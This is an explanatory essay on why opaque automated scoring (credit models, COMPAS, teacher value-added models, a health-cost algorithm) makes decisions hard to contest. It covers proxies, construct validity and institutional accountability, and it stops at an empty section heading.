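# Accountability and transparency of automated decision systems: why opaque scoring undermines contestability

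## What is an automated decision, and what does it mean to contest one?

An automated decision system is software, together with the data and procedures around it, that makes or largely determines a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to inform sentences, and public agencies to allocate housing and benefits. Many of these systems compute a score for each person, a number that often estimates a probability, such as the chance that she will repay a loan. Large institutions have usually offered people some way to hear the reasons for a decision and point out mistakes. Both are harder when the score is opaque, meaning that the affected person cannot, for whatever reason, find out how it was produced.

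A decision can count as automated even when a person makes the final choice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts a decision as partly automated even if the system only presents a score to an officer, who then decides. The guide includes systems that assist or replace human judgement, so it excludes software that only turns away people under 18 where a regulation sets that age limit. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similarly broad definition and contrasts it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which reserves its stricter standards for solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

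In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish between software that applies rules people wrote by hand, software that imitates past human judgements (such as an essay grader trained on teachers' marks), and software that learns its own rule by finding what predicts some outcome. Credit scores like those discussed here belong to the last kind, so a bank can use one without anyone there having decided how much a missed phone bill should count.

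### One refusal, step by step

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 to illustrate how precisely one can test an algorithmic decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of those numbers, and the score is the bank's estimate of the probability that she will repay.

The decision starts with data from her form, her bank account and public records. Software turns these data into features, the measured properties that the model takes as input, such as her debt-to-income ratio. She earns $2,500 a month and pays $500 of it towards debts, so her ratio is 20%. But the bank's file still lists a car loan that she has paid off, at $375 a month, so the bank calculates 35%. The model, a formula fitted to the histories of past borrowers, combines this figure with the other features and returns a score of 0.73. That is below the threshold,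 the score at which the decision changes, here from refusal to approval. The bank sends her a letter that gives a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio as the reasons for the refusal. If she objects and the bank has an appeal procedure, an appeal begins.

Cobbe et al. treat automated decision-making as a process that runs from commissioning a system, through design, training and testing, to the effects of its decisions and any later investigation. Long before the applicant filled in her form, people at the bank or its supplier had chosen what to predict, which past borrowers to learn from and where to put the threshold, and any of those choices can be the reason she has no loan.

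### Five things she could dispute

1. **The data about her.** She would need the record that the bank used, proof of the true values, and a rerun of the model showing that the correction lifts her above 0.80.
2. **The quantity the model predicts.** She would need the bank's definition of the predicted outcome (any late payment in the first year, perhaps) and evidence that it differs from the creditworthiness the bank says it is judging, which is a question of construct validity: whether a measurement captures what it claims to capture.
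3. **The model.** She would need evidence that it misjudges people with her features, such as the repayment records of similar borrowers or the verdicts of other models that perform equally well.
4. **The threshold.** She would need the bank's reasons for choosing 0.80, with figures on how many reliable borrowers that choice turns away and how many bad loans it prevents.
5. **Whether the bank followed its stated rule.** She would need a trustworthy record of the inputs, model version and threshold that the bank applied to her, to set beside the rule it had fixed in advance.

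A wrong entry in a file may be the easiest of these to correct in person. Barocas and colleagues observe that an applicant can tell a loan officer her credit file contains an error, while an automated form may offer no place to report it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman they call Aisha because of her debt-to-income ratio, which may be wrong because of a clerical slip, a faulty formula or outdated records. They recommend that the bank simply show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

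A person can dispute what a system predicts even when all the data in their file are correct. For example, police departments often use arrests as a proxy for crimes because arrest data are easy to get. Even if every arrest in the dataset is real, the system may be predicting arrests rather than crimes.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), which also uses the example of a loan applicant, instead distinguishes objections to a single output, to the reasoning that led to it, and to the model as a whole. That division works well for faults in the model but less well for the paid-off car loan, where the model may have reasoned correctly from a false figure. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum and colleagues (2020) treat a challenge as a request to verify that the system followed its formal specification in that instance. The answer leaves little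 room for interpretation, but this procedure doesn't help the applicant if the specification itself is the problem.

### Two senses in which the refusal could be wrong

"The bank got it wrong" can mean that she would in fact have repaid, or that the facts about her justified a better score than she got. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give each meaning a definition. Let Y be 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Let x stand for her true features and x̃ for the features in the bank's file. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for someone with features x, let p̂ be the model's estimate of it, and let τ be the threshold. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, there are three decisions to compare:

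- The *normatively correct* decision is d* = Y: lend to her if she would repay.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise: lend to her if her true features make repayment likely enough.
- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise: lend to her if the model, fed with the bank's file, says so.

A bank's decision about an applicant, d̂(x̃), is normatively contestable when it differs from d*, the decision her true state calls for. It is epistemically contestable when it differs from d(x), the decision her data warrant. The normative standard is only what the bank itself set out to do, and calling it "normative" does not imply moral approval.

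Many refusals can be normatively incorrect without being epistemically incorrect. Suppose the applicant's 0.73 probability of repayment is exactly right, and a hundred applicants share her features. The bank refuses all of them, though about 73 would have repaid. Those 73 refusals are normatively incorrect, but they are not epistemically incorrect, because a bank that lends only above 0.80 has accepted in advance that it will turn such people away. Now suppose her true probability is 0.85, and a fault in the model or her file lowered the estimate to 0.73. The refusal is then epistemically incorrect, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

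Of the two, a normative error is the more powerful to prove, but usually the harder. Nobody can observe repayment at the time of the decision, and once the bank has refused the applicant, she has no loan to repay. Freiesleben and colleagues think the nearest substitute is evidence the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, which could raise her estimated probability of repayment above the threshold. But an applicant whose every known circumstance points to default might still win the lottery and repay, and no appeal could have shown that beforehand.

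She has more grounds for contesting epistemic errors. She can show that x̃ differs from x and that the difference changes the result, as with the car loan. She can also point to predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give the same person different decisions. If half of the models the bank could just as reasonably have chosen would approve her, the bank has little reason to be confident in the one that rejected her.

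These definitions cover only some of the five disputes listed. They take the bank's aim and threshold as given, so they exclude a complaint that 0.80 is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside. The definitions also equate the actual decision with the result of applying the model and threshold, so they leave out cases where a bank departs from its own rule. But they do give people a way to hold the bank to its own standard, which it would find hard to reject. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation without reaching court, and such a standard matters a good deal in a negotiation.

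### Understanding a refusal and overturning it

Several words that sound alike name quite different things the applicant might get.

*Transparency* is disclosure of information about a system to the public, a regulator, a court or the affected person. The bank could publish its threshold and its model's accuracy, and she would still not know about the car loan. An *explanation* is a statement of why the system gave a particular result, like the reasons in her letter. A common form is the counterfactual explanation, which names a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, for example that the bank would have approved her if her income had been $5,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests that explanations could help people find grounds for a challenge, such as inaccurate data or problematic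 inferences. They sometimes do, but understanding her letter may not help her show that the ratio in it is false. Stewart attributes the difference between explanation and contestation partly to control, since the organisation chooses what an explanation contains, whereas a person who wants to challenge a decision has to be able to direct the inquiry herself.

*Recourse* means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, draw on earlier work to point out that recourse in this sense assumes the original decision was correct. That assumption is wrong for this applicant, since advising her to cut her monthly repayments by $375 would mean telling her to pay off a loan she has already paid off.

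*Contestation* means showing that a decision already made was wrong and asking for its reversal. *Contestability* is the degree to which a system and its procedures make it possible to contest a wrong decision successfully. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no consensus on what contestability is, but broad agreement that it exists to protect individuals. They argue that people need a way to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing the challenge, as well as an explanation. Stewart lists five places where a challenge can fail. A person may get no reasons, or may get reasons without evidence, like the applicant with her letter, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. Where an appeal exists, it may lack standards for success, or a successful appeal may change nothing.

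Huang and Grote contrast recourse and contestability with *justification*, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Justification covers the whole population, and the burden of proof lies with developers and the institutions that rely on the model. Recourse concerns a future decision about one person, and contestability a past one. When someone contests a decision, the burden shifts to her to find the error. A model that is right about 95 borrowers in 100 may be justified and still be wrong about her. Huang and Grote ask her only for enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. That seems a sensible standard for someone who has seen neither her file nor the model, so long as the reviewer can look at both.

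Huang and Grote disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues about how the bank will behave. Huang and Grote regard contestation as adversarial, because an institution that admits an error risks losing trust or incurring liability. Freiesleben and colleagues base their account on shared interests, since the bank wants borrowers who repay and the applicant wants to prove that she is one, though they acknowledge that many real settings are less friendly. The bank's response probably depends largely on the kind of error. It would lose little by correcting one car loan decision, and would gain a customer, but conceding that the model misjudges everyone with a short credit history could reopen thousands of refusals.

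*Auditability* means that someone other than a system's operator can examine its records or behaviour. Cobbe and colleagues propose keeping records at every stage of the process, technical and organisational, so that a reviewer can examine both individual decisions and the whole process. The applicant need not receive these records, but if the bank never logged which model version scored her, neither she nor a regulator can establish afterwards whether the bank followed its rule.

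*Accountability* requires someone to whom the bank must answer. In the usual definition, which the political scientist Mark Bovens sets out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court, a parliament or an audit office can be a forum. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be formal penalties. By this standard, a bank that publishes its entire scoring model on a website has been transparent but has not yet accounted to anyone, because no forum is scrutinising what it published. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's definition, notes that records help when they support giving an account to a forum.

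The applicant's place in this relationship is less clear. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats regulators as the forum and the public as a third party, which often has to go through the courts to have any influence. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) gives injured people a stronger position, because suffering harm through blameworthy action is almost always enough to make someone a member of the forum, with the power to demand explanations. The difference matters because an institution can be fully accountable to one party and hardly at all to another. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites research that found the World Bank highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a lender could satisfy its supervisor about its overall default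 rate without ever having to discuss the car loan with the applicant.

Lechterman also argues that accountability is mainly a way to verify compliance with standards that people have already settled, and cannot itself supply those standards. An examiner can therefore check whether the bank applied 0.80 to every applicant, but cannot judge whether 0.80 is too high until a law, a regulator or the bank itself has set a limit on how many reliable borrowers the bank may refuse.

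## What is lost when a judgement becomes a measurement?

The loan applicant's score of 0.73 is the estimated probability of an outcome that people at the bank or its supplier chose. Suppose her file is correct and the model is accurate, but the bank counts a past borrower as having repaid only if she was never more than 30 days late in the first year. Of 100 borrowers like the applicant, 73 pass that test, and another 15 fall behind once and then repay the whole loan. Had the bank counted everyone who eventually repays, her score would have been 0.88, above the threshold of 0.80, though the bank might then have moved the threshold too. She has no error in her file or the model to challenge, because the refusal depends on how the bank defines creditworthiness.

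Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow terms for such choices from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness, teacher effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Designers operationalize a construct when they choose observable data and a formula to stand for it. The formula, called a *measurement model*, always rests on assumptions about how the data relate to the construct. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization. People who treat the two as the same thing will not find the mismatch, because they will not compare them.

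### The simplest model

Jacobs and Wallach's simplest case is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position in relation to others. Let s be her status, i her true income and î the income on record. The crudest possible measurement takes two equations:

s = i and î = i, therefore s = î.

Treating status as equal to income (s = i) assumes that nothing else contributes to status. A wealthy artist with a low income would be scored far too low. A designer could choose another formula, or add wealth, education and occupation, but each of these brings its own assumptions. Treating recorded income as equal to actual income (î = i) assumes that the record contains no error. Once recorded incomes are stored in a database column headed "socioeconomic status", people who use the column can't see either assumption.

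Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, shows how the assumption about records can fail. Jacobs and Wallach take the case from Human Rights Watch. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into her account during a one-month period, which started on a day set by the date of her claim. If she received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in one period, and the system would count her monthly wage as £2,000 and pay her too little. A period that began on 31 March would have included only the second payment. The claimant could check the amounts and dates of both payments against her payslips and find them all correct.

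Errors in ruler readings can reasonably be treated as random, so they cancel out and the average of many readings approaches a person's true height. Designers often assume the same of errors in records. Jacobs and Wallach contrast ruler readings with the heights people report on dating websites, which both men and women exaggerate, but men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not remove that error, and anyone who treated it as random would misjudge men and women by different amounts.

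### Test results in place of teaching

Many American school districts rate teachers with *value-added models*, which estimate how much each teacher contributed to her pupils' progress. A widely used one is the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), from the software company SAS. For pupils who take tests in consecutive years, its main equation comes down to this:

pupil's score = district average + sum of (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

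The sum includes the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers. Suppose the district average is 70. Last year the pupil had a single teacher, whose effect was +2. This year a teacher with an effect of +4 takes three quarters of the lessons, and one with an effect of −4 takes the rest. The formula gives 70 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 74, before error. Nobody knows the teachers' effects, so the software finds the values that best fit many pupils' scores. It starts by assuming that every teacher is average, then adjusts her estimated effect up or down as evidence accumulates. A teacher's effectiveness is then the district average plus the sum of her effects on her pupils.

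The largest assumption is that test results capture everything that makes a teacher effective. The equation also assumes that only teachers and random error affect a pupil's results. If building work disrupts one classroom for a term, the formula doesn't account for it, and the software will tend to attribute the damage to the teacher. Jacobs and Wallach add that the true relationship between teaching and results may be more complicated than a weighted sum.

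*Weapons of Math Destruction*, by Cathy O'Neil, describes the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A value-added model gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The swing means that at least one score was badly wrong, or that the model was measuring something other than his teaching. It does not show which score was wrong, so a teacher can prove that the model is unstable and still not have proved that they teach well.

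### Arrests in place of crimes

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that American courts, prisons and probation services use to judge how likely someone is to reoffend. It uses official records and the person's own answers to score them from 1 to 10. *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a set of answers from the manufacturer, Northpointe, to agencies considering the tool, gives the outcome behind the general recidivism scale as "any arrest (misdemeanor or felony) within two years", but the same answer then reports how well the scale predicted offences. A Michigan handbook, *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), lists a scale named "Violent Felony Offense" but defines it as the likelihood of being arrested for one within three years. Lansing's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (2012) is more exact and describes the recidivism scale as a prediction of rearrest.

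Northpointe's definition of reoffending counts arrests rather than crimes, so it includes an innocent woman arrested by mistake and misses a burglar who is never caught. People who behave identically will also have different chances of arrest if the police patrol some districts more heavily than others. A defendant from a heavily policed district could therefore receive a high score that is accurate as a forecast of arrest but misleading as a forecast of crime.

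The best-known criticism of COMPAS, by the news organisation ProPublica, used the same proxy. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked how many faced new charges within two years, the benchmark that the tool's creators used. Only 20% of those whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes were charged with one in that time. This is strong evidence that the tool predicts its target poorly, but it doesn't show whether the target was the right one. Jacobs and Wallach warn about a similar problem when people validate one tool against another. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which would be falsely reassuring.

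Recidivism seems more contested than Jacobs and Wallach suggest when they count it among the relatively uncontested constructs. John Jay REC (2026), a research centre at John Jay College in New York, asks whether a person with a conviction for a violent felony has relapsed if police later arrest her for a minor property offence, and how long to watch before concluding that a tendency has passed. A designer could also count only charges that end in conviction, or stop counting after six months, and each of these choices would give some defendants a different score.

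### Costs in place of needs

The most detailed evidence about a proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and time with nurses. Places are expensive, so the programmes use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The software's designers assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and many use predicted costs to estimate those needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product that works this way.

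The researchers could see the software's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely can. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical spending. It automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

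Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To see how this affected enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the software selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

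Yet the software worked as designed. Black and White patients with the same score later cost roughly the same, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. An examiner who tested the predictions against costs would have found almost no racial bias. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, which affect even insured patients, and to mistrust of the health system and unequal treatment within it. Because the software measured health by spending, it scored people who received less care as healthier.

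Cost was a reasonable choice. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, insurers already hold accurate cost data, and the programmes aim partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether other reasonable choices would have produced the same result. They trained three models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted, and looked at the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

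| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. A hospital could not have used accuracy to choose which outcome to predict, since each model was best at predicting the outcome it was designed for.

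The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. No patient could have prompted this correction by confirming every diagnosis and bill in her own file, because the fault would appear only when someone compared the illnesses of thousands of people with equal scores.

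### Objections that tests of a measurement support

Jacobs and Wallach want developers to look for such mismatches before deploying a system. They recommend checking reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar results, and construct validity, which they divide into seven aspects. They wrote for researchers and practitioners, but each test also corresponds to an objection that someone with a bad score might raise.

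| Test | What it asks | An objection it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same while the construct does? | A teacher taught as she always had, and her score rose from 6 to 96. |
| Face validity | Does the result look plausible? | A claimant who has never earned more than £1,000 a month has a recorded wage of £2,000. |
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A defendant's score treats a mistaken arrest as a crime. |
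| Convergent validity | Does the result agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher's score is low, but her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praise her work. |
| Discriminant validity | Does the result follow some other construct too closely? | A score for illness partly reflects how easily a patient can see a doctor. |
| Predictive validity | Does the result predict related facts that the model left out? | Patients with equal scores have very different blood pressure and kidney function. |
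| Hypothesis validity | Does the result bear out what people have good reason to believe about the construct? | Losing a job usually makes repayment harder, but a bank's scores do not fall when borrowers lose theirs. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the result? | Teachers drill pupils for the test because a low score could cost them their jobs. |

Content validity has three parts. People may disagree about what the construct is, as with recidivism. They may agree on the construct but object to which data the designers included. Or they may accept the data but object to how the formula combines them, as a teacher might if she thinks the effects of good and bad teaching do not simply add up. Evidence that would settle one of these disputes may be useless for another. For example, new data on unsolved crimes could show how much arrests miss, but not whether a minor theft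 after a violent felony counts as recidivism.

Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, could use the convergent test to challenge her value-added score, which in O'Neil's account was low despite her excellent reviews. Her objection is strong only if the reviews are themselves a good measure of teaching, and an employer could reply that principals favour people they like. Similarly, a difference between two scores doesn't always show that a measure is unreliable, since the quality itself may have changed, as when a teacher has one bad year.

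Developers usually run a narrower check than a test of predictive validity. A bank normally tests a credit model on past borrowers whose records it held back during training, which shows only whether the model predicts the chosen outcome, late payment. A test of predictive validity would compare the scores with a related outcome that the bank left out, such as whether borrowers who fell behind later repaid in full. The health software would have failed this kind of test even though it would have passed the usual check.

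Consequential validity belongs on the list because using a score can change how accurate it is. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, takes the case for including it from Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, who held that the definition of a measure changes how people use it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* traces a related observation to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that people who know how others assess them start to optimise the metric instead of the aim behind it. If teachers respond to value-added scores by narrowing their lessons to the test, test results become a worse proxy for good teaching than they were when the district adopted the scores.

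A single person can use only some of these tests. Clifford had both of his scores and Wysocki had her reviews, but a patient or borrower who suspects poor discriminant or predictive validity needs data about thousands of other people. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that construct validity is a matter of degree. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it makes an appeal harder because the institution can concede that its score is imperfect and still maintain that it is good enough. Unless someone has specified beforehand how good the score must be, the person appealing has no standard for showing that it falls short.

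### How a choice of proxy escapes accountability

Jacobs argues that the assumptions inside a measurement are decisions that reflect the values of whoever makes them. She imagines an employer who defines "employee quality" as average salary over the past three years. A woman whose last company paid her less than a man for the same work would then count as a worse employee. The employer may not have intended this, but this definition carries the old pay gap into the new hiring round. Similarly, the choice between the three health models largely determined which real patients would get extra care. Jacobs calls measurement a form of *governance* because a designer who decides what counts as need or quality also largely decides who gets what.

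Once a choice is built into a measurement, people can no longer see who made it or why. If a bank's lending committee resolved to refuse everyone likely to pay a month late, its members could expect someone to ask for their reasons. People who see only a column of numbers headed "creditworthiness" are not prompted to ask. *The Hidden Governance in AI* (Jacobs and Mulligan, 2022) describes software that ranks public comments on proposed regulations by relevance. Officials can disagree about what is relevant, but the software applies a single definition, which an outside vendor may have chosen. In such cases, Jacobs and Mulligan write, "previously visible and contestable decisions are now masked". They add that many agencies buy these systems through a procurement process that gives the public no say in the design.

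COMPAS shows that an institution can disclose its choice of proxy and still hide it from the people who use the score. Northpointe told prospective customers in writing that it counted arrests, but a judge who reads "recidivism risk: 8" sees a word that ordinarily refers to crimes. In the same document, Northpointe says that agencies may set their own cut points to reflect local policy and tolerance of risk, so a rural community might treat a violence score of 7 as high while a city sets the threshold at 8 or 9. Northpointe thus presents the cut point as a policy on which communities may differ, but the use of arrests as a technical fact about how it built the scale.

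A person who has been scored can still dispute her data, but not the choice of what the data stand for. A teacher can show that a pupil was never in her class, and a defendant can show that an arrest on his record belongs to another man, but neither correction challenges the decision to judge teaching by tests or crime by arrests. To challenge that decision, a person needs someone who admits to having made it and has given reasons she can answer. A hospital can say that it bought the software, and the manufacturer can say, correctly, that predicting costs was standard across the industry. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor that must justify its conduct, and here each party can regard the decision as someone else's.

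This argument is based on the work of Jacobs and Wallach, who apply it mainly to fairness. Their published paper concludes that measurement modelling promotes transparency and accountability because it makes people state and test their assumptions. An earlier draft said that people who fail to distinguish constructs from operationalizations make society "less fair, less transparent, and less accountable". It cited two law review articles for this, *Accountable Algorithms* by Kroll and colleagues and *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* by Selbst and Barocas. There is good evidence that hidden proxies do harm, especially in health care, but weaker evidence that they defeat *appeals*, since none of these cases compares people who knew about the proxy with people who did not. The teachers who sued over EVAAS scores in Houston, for instance, mainly challenged the lack of due process.

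Claims that a system is fair can hide a judgement in the same way. ProPublica objected that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers later proved that, outside special cases, no score can meet both standards when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach say the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, though they seemed to be arguing about statistics. They want people to debate such values openly, because those most affected by a system find it harder to join a dispute conducted in mathematical terms.

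### Could an institution do without proxies?

A bank could fairly object that this argument applies to human judgement too. Nobody can observe creditworthiness, so every lender must rely on signs of it. A loan officer conducting an interview will consider the applicant's job, manner and perhaps clothes. A principal judges a teacher from a few visits to her classroom. Without the score, such decisions would still rely on proxies, but nobody would have written them down.

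Human judgement did little to correct the proxy in the health study. Doctors could enrol patients whom the software only referred to them, and 19.2% of the patients who ended up in the programme were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The written proxy had an advantage over a doctor's hunch, because researchers could find the fault in it and the manufacturer could change it for everyone at once.

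The objection succeeds against anyone who wants institutions to stop using proxies, but it does not excuse an institution from explaining its choice of proxy. The hospital had to use some proxy for need, but it had at least three to choose from, and the need for a proxy is no reason to prefer total costs to chronic conditions. An explanation matters more when the proxy affects more people. A loan officer who is a poor judge of character misjudges only her own customers, whereas by industry estimates health systems apply tools of the kind that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to about 200 million Americans a year.

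Institutions can also give reasons for choosing a proxy. Jacobs and Mulligan propose that public agencies allow expert review and public comment on how a concept is defined and how a system measures it. They think case law on formulas and numerical cut-offs can help identify which choices need this scrutiny. Their examples include turning a vague term such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, and deciding whether wrongly granting a benefit is worse than wrongly refusing one. These proposals rest on the duties of government agencies, so they would not bind a private bank. But a bank could state in its refusal letter that it counts any payment more than 30 days late as a failure to repay, and explain why it uses that measure instead of counting unpaid loans. An applicant with seasonal work could then reply that she falls behind every February and has always caught up by May.

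## What is missed when only the model is examined?

An applicant who wants to explain that she falls behind on payments every February needs someone at the bank to listen. Testing the bank's model will not show whether anyone there would, because a model consists only of inputs, outputs and a formula connecting them. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argue that research on fair machine learning has mostly examined the model and left out the institution around it.

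In computer science, *abstraction* means describing a component by what goes in and what comes out. A programmer can use a sorting routine without knowing how it works or where the list came from. This does no harm with sorting, since anyone can check the result by looking at the list. But Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness and due process are properties of whole social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, so nobody can establish them for one component alone.

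"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps" that people fall into when they leave out the social setting. The paper is written for designers and mentions appeals only briefly, so the loan applicant's case extends its argument.

### The people who act on the score

The *framing trap* is failing to model the whole system in which fairness has to hold. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask only how well a model's outputs match the data. In the data frame, where most work on fairness takes place, they also question the inputs and the outcome the model predicts. In the sociotechnical frame, they also examine the people and institutions that use the result.

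One example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The court then releases her, sets bail or detains her, and people judge these outcomes, rather than the prediction, as fair or unfair. A developer might guarantee that certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity below some percentage. But if judges follow the tool only some of the time, they are in effect using different cut-offs, and if they depart from it more often for one group, the guarantee may be worthless.

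The same could happen at the applicant's bank. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and the model recommends approving 600 of the men and 570 of the women. The bank reports a gap of three percentage points, within its own limit of five. Loan officers then make exceptions, approving 60 men who scored below the 0.80 cutoff and refusing 40 women who scored above it. The bank's report about the model is still accurate, but the bank has approved 660 men and 530 women, a gap of 13 points.

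The applicant may have a strong objection if officers made exceptions for men who also scored 0.73 but never considered one for her. To raise it, she needs to know that officers can override the score, how often they do so and for whom. She could have the model's entire code and training data and find none of this. She might also overlook that, if an officer has the authority to approve her at 0.73, she can try to persuade the officer, which is easier than proving that the model is faulty.

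### A formula in place of a procedure

The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a concept like fairness. It resembles confusing a construct with its proxy, but a better proxy would not fix it, because fairness is partly a matter of procedure, which the formula leaves out.

Selbst and colleagues illustrate this with a guideline from American employment law, under which selecting one group at less than 80% of the rate of another is a warning sign. Researchers have turned the guideline into a formula for "disparate impact". If an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women who take a test, the ratio is 70%, and the employer fails. In law, that is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The rejected women can then try to show that the employer refused to use an equally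 effective but less discriminatory alternative. The formula leaves out this exchange of reasons, in which a person can object.

Fairness also depends on context. An employer who wrongly lets someone through a first screening loses an hour on an interview, while a court that wrongly labels someone dangerous may keep him in jail, so the two may need to equalise different kinds of error. People also dispute what fairness requires, and courts, legislatures and campaigners change the answer over time. A designer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that dispute.

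Suppose the applicant's bank makes its officers' decisions consistent and reports equal approval rates for men and women, but still refuses her because of the car loan she has paid off. If it also approves another woman by mistake, the two errors cancel out, and the approval rate for women is what it would have been without them. Two banks can also have identical figures even if a named officer at one can correct her file, rerun the model and reverse the refusal, while nobody at the other reads her letter. The fairness metric does not depend on who may hear her objection, what evidence she may bring or whether the person who hears it can change the decision.

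A good metric can even make it harder for her to get her complaint heard. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term *rhetorical closure* from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who use it for cases where a group declares a problem solved and moves on, sometimes after redefining it as one the group can solve. A bank that has certified its model as fair may think it has already answered her complaint.

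The bank could try to fix this by adding more metrics. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite list of them can certify that a model is fair. Let X stand for a person's features. A typical criterion takes some quantity c(X), such as whether the model approves her, and requires its average to be equal in groups a and b:

E[c(X) | a] − E[c(X) | b] = 0.

Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the two groups' data as a vector, δ, and each criterion as a direction, v. The gap that a criterion measures is v·δ, which is zero when v and δ are at right angles. Passing every criterion on a list therefore shows only that δ is at right angles to all of them. Unless the groups' data are identical, δ is not zero, and a new criterion that points along δ will show a gap. For example, suppose everyone in group a earns $2,500 a month, while half of group b earns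 $1,500 and half earns $3,500. A criterion that compares average incomes shows no gap, but one that compares the shares earning over $3,000 shows 0% in group a and 50% in group b.

Under the theorem, any detectable difference between groups counts as potential unfairness, which is much broader than most people's idea of it. Smola and Smola also show that, under standard assumptions, adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining gap. But someone still has to decide which differences matter, and no criterion of this kind would detect that a bank has no appeals desk.

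### When the metric improves and the errors get worse

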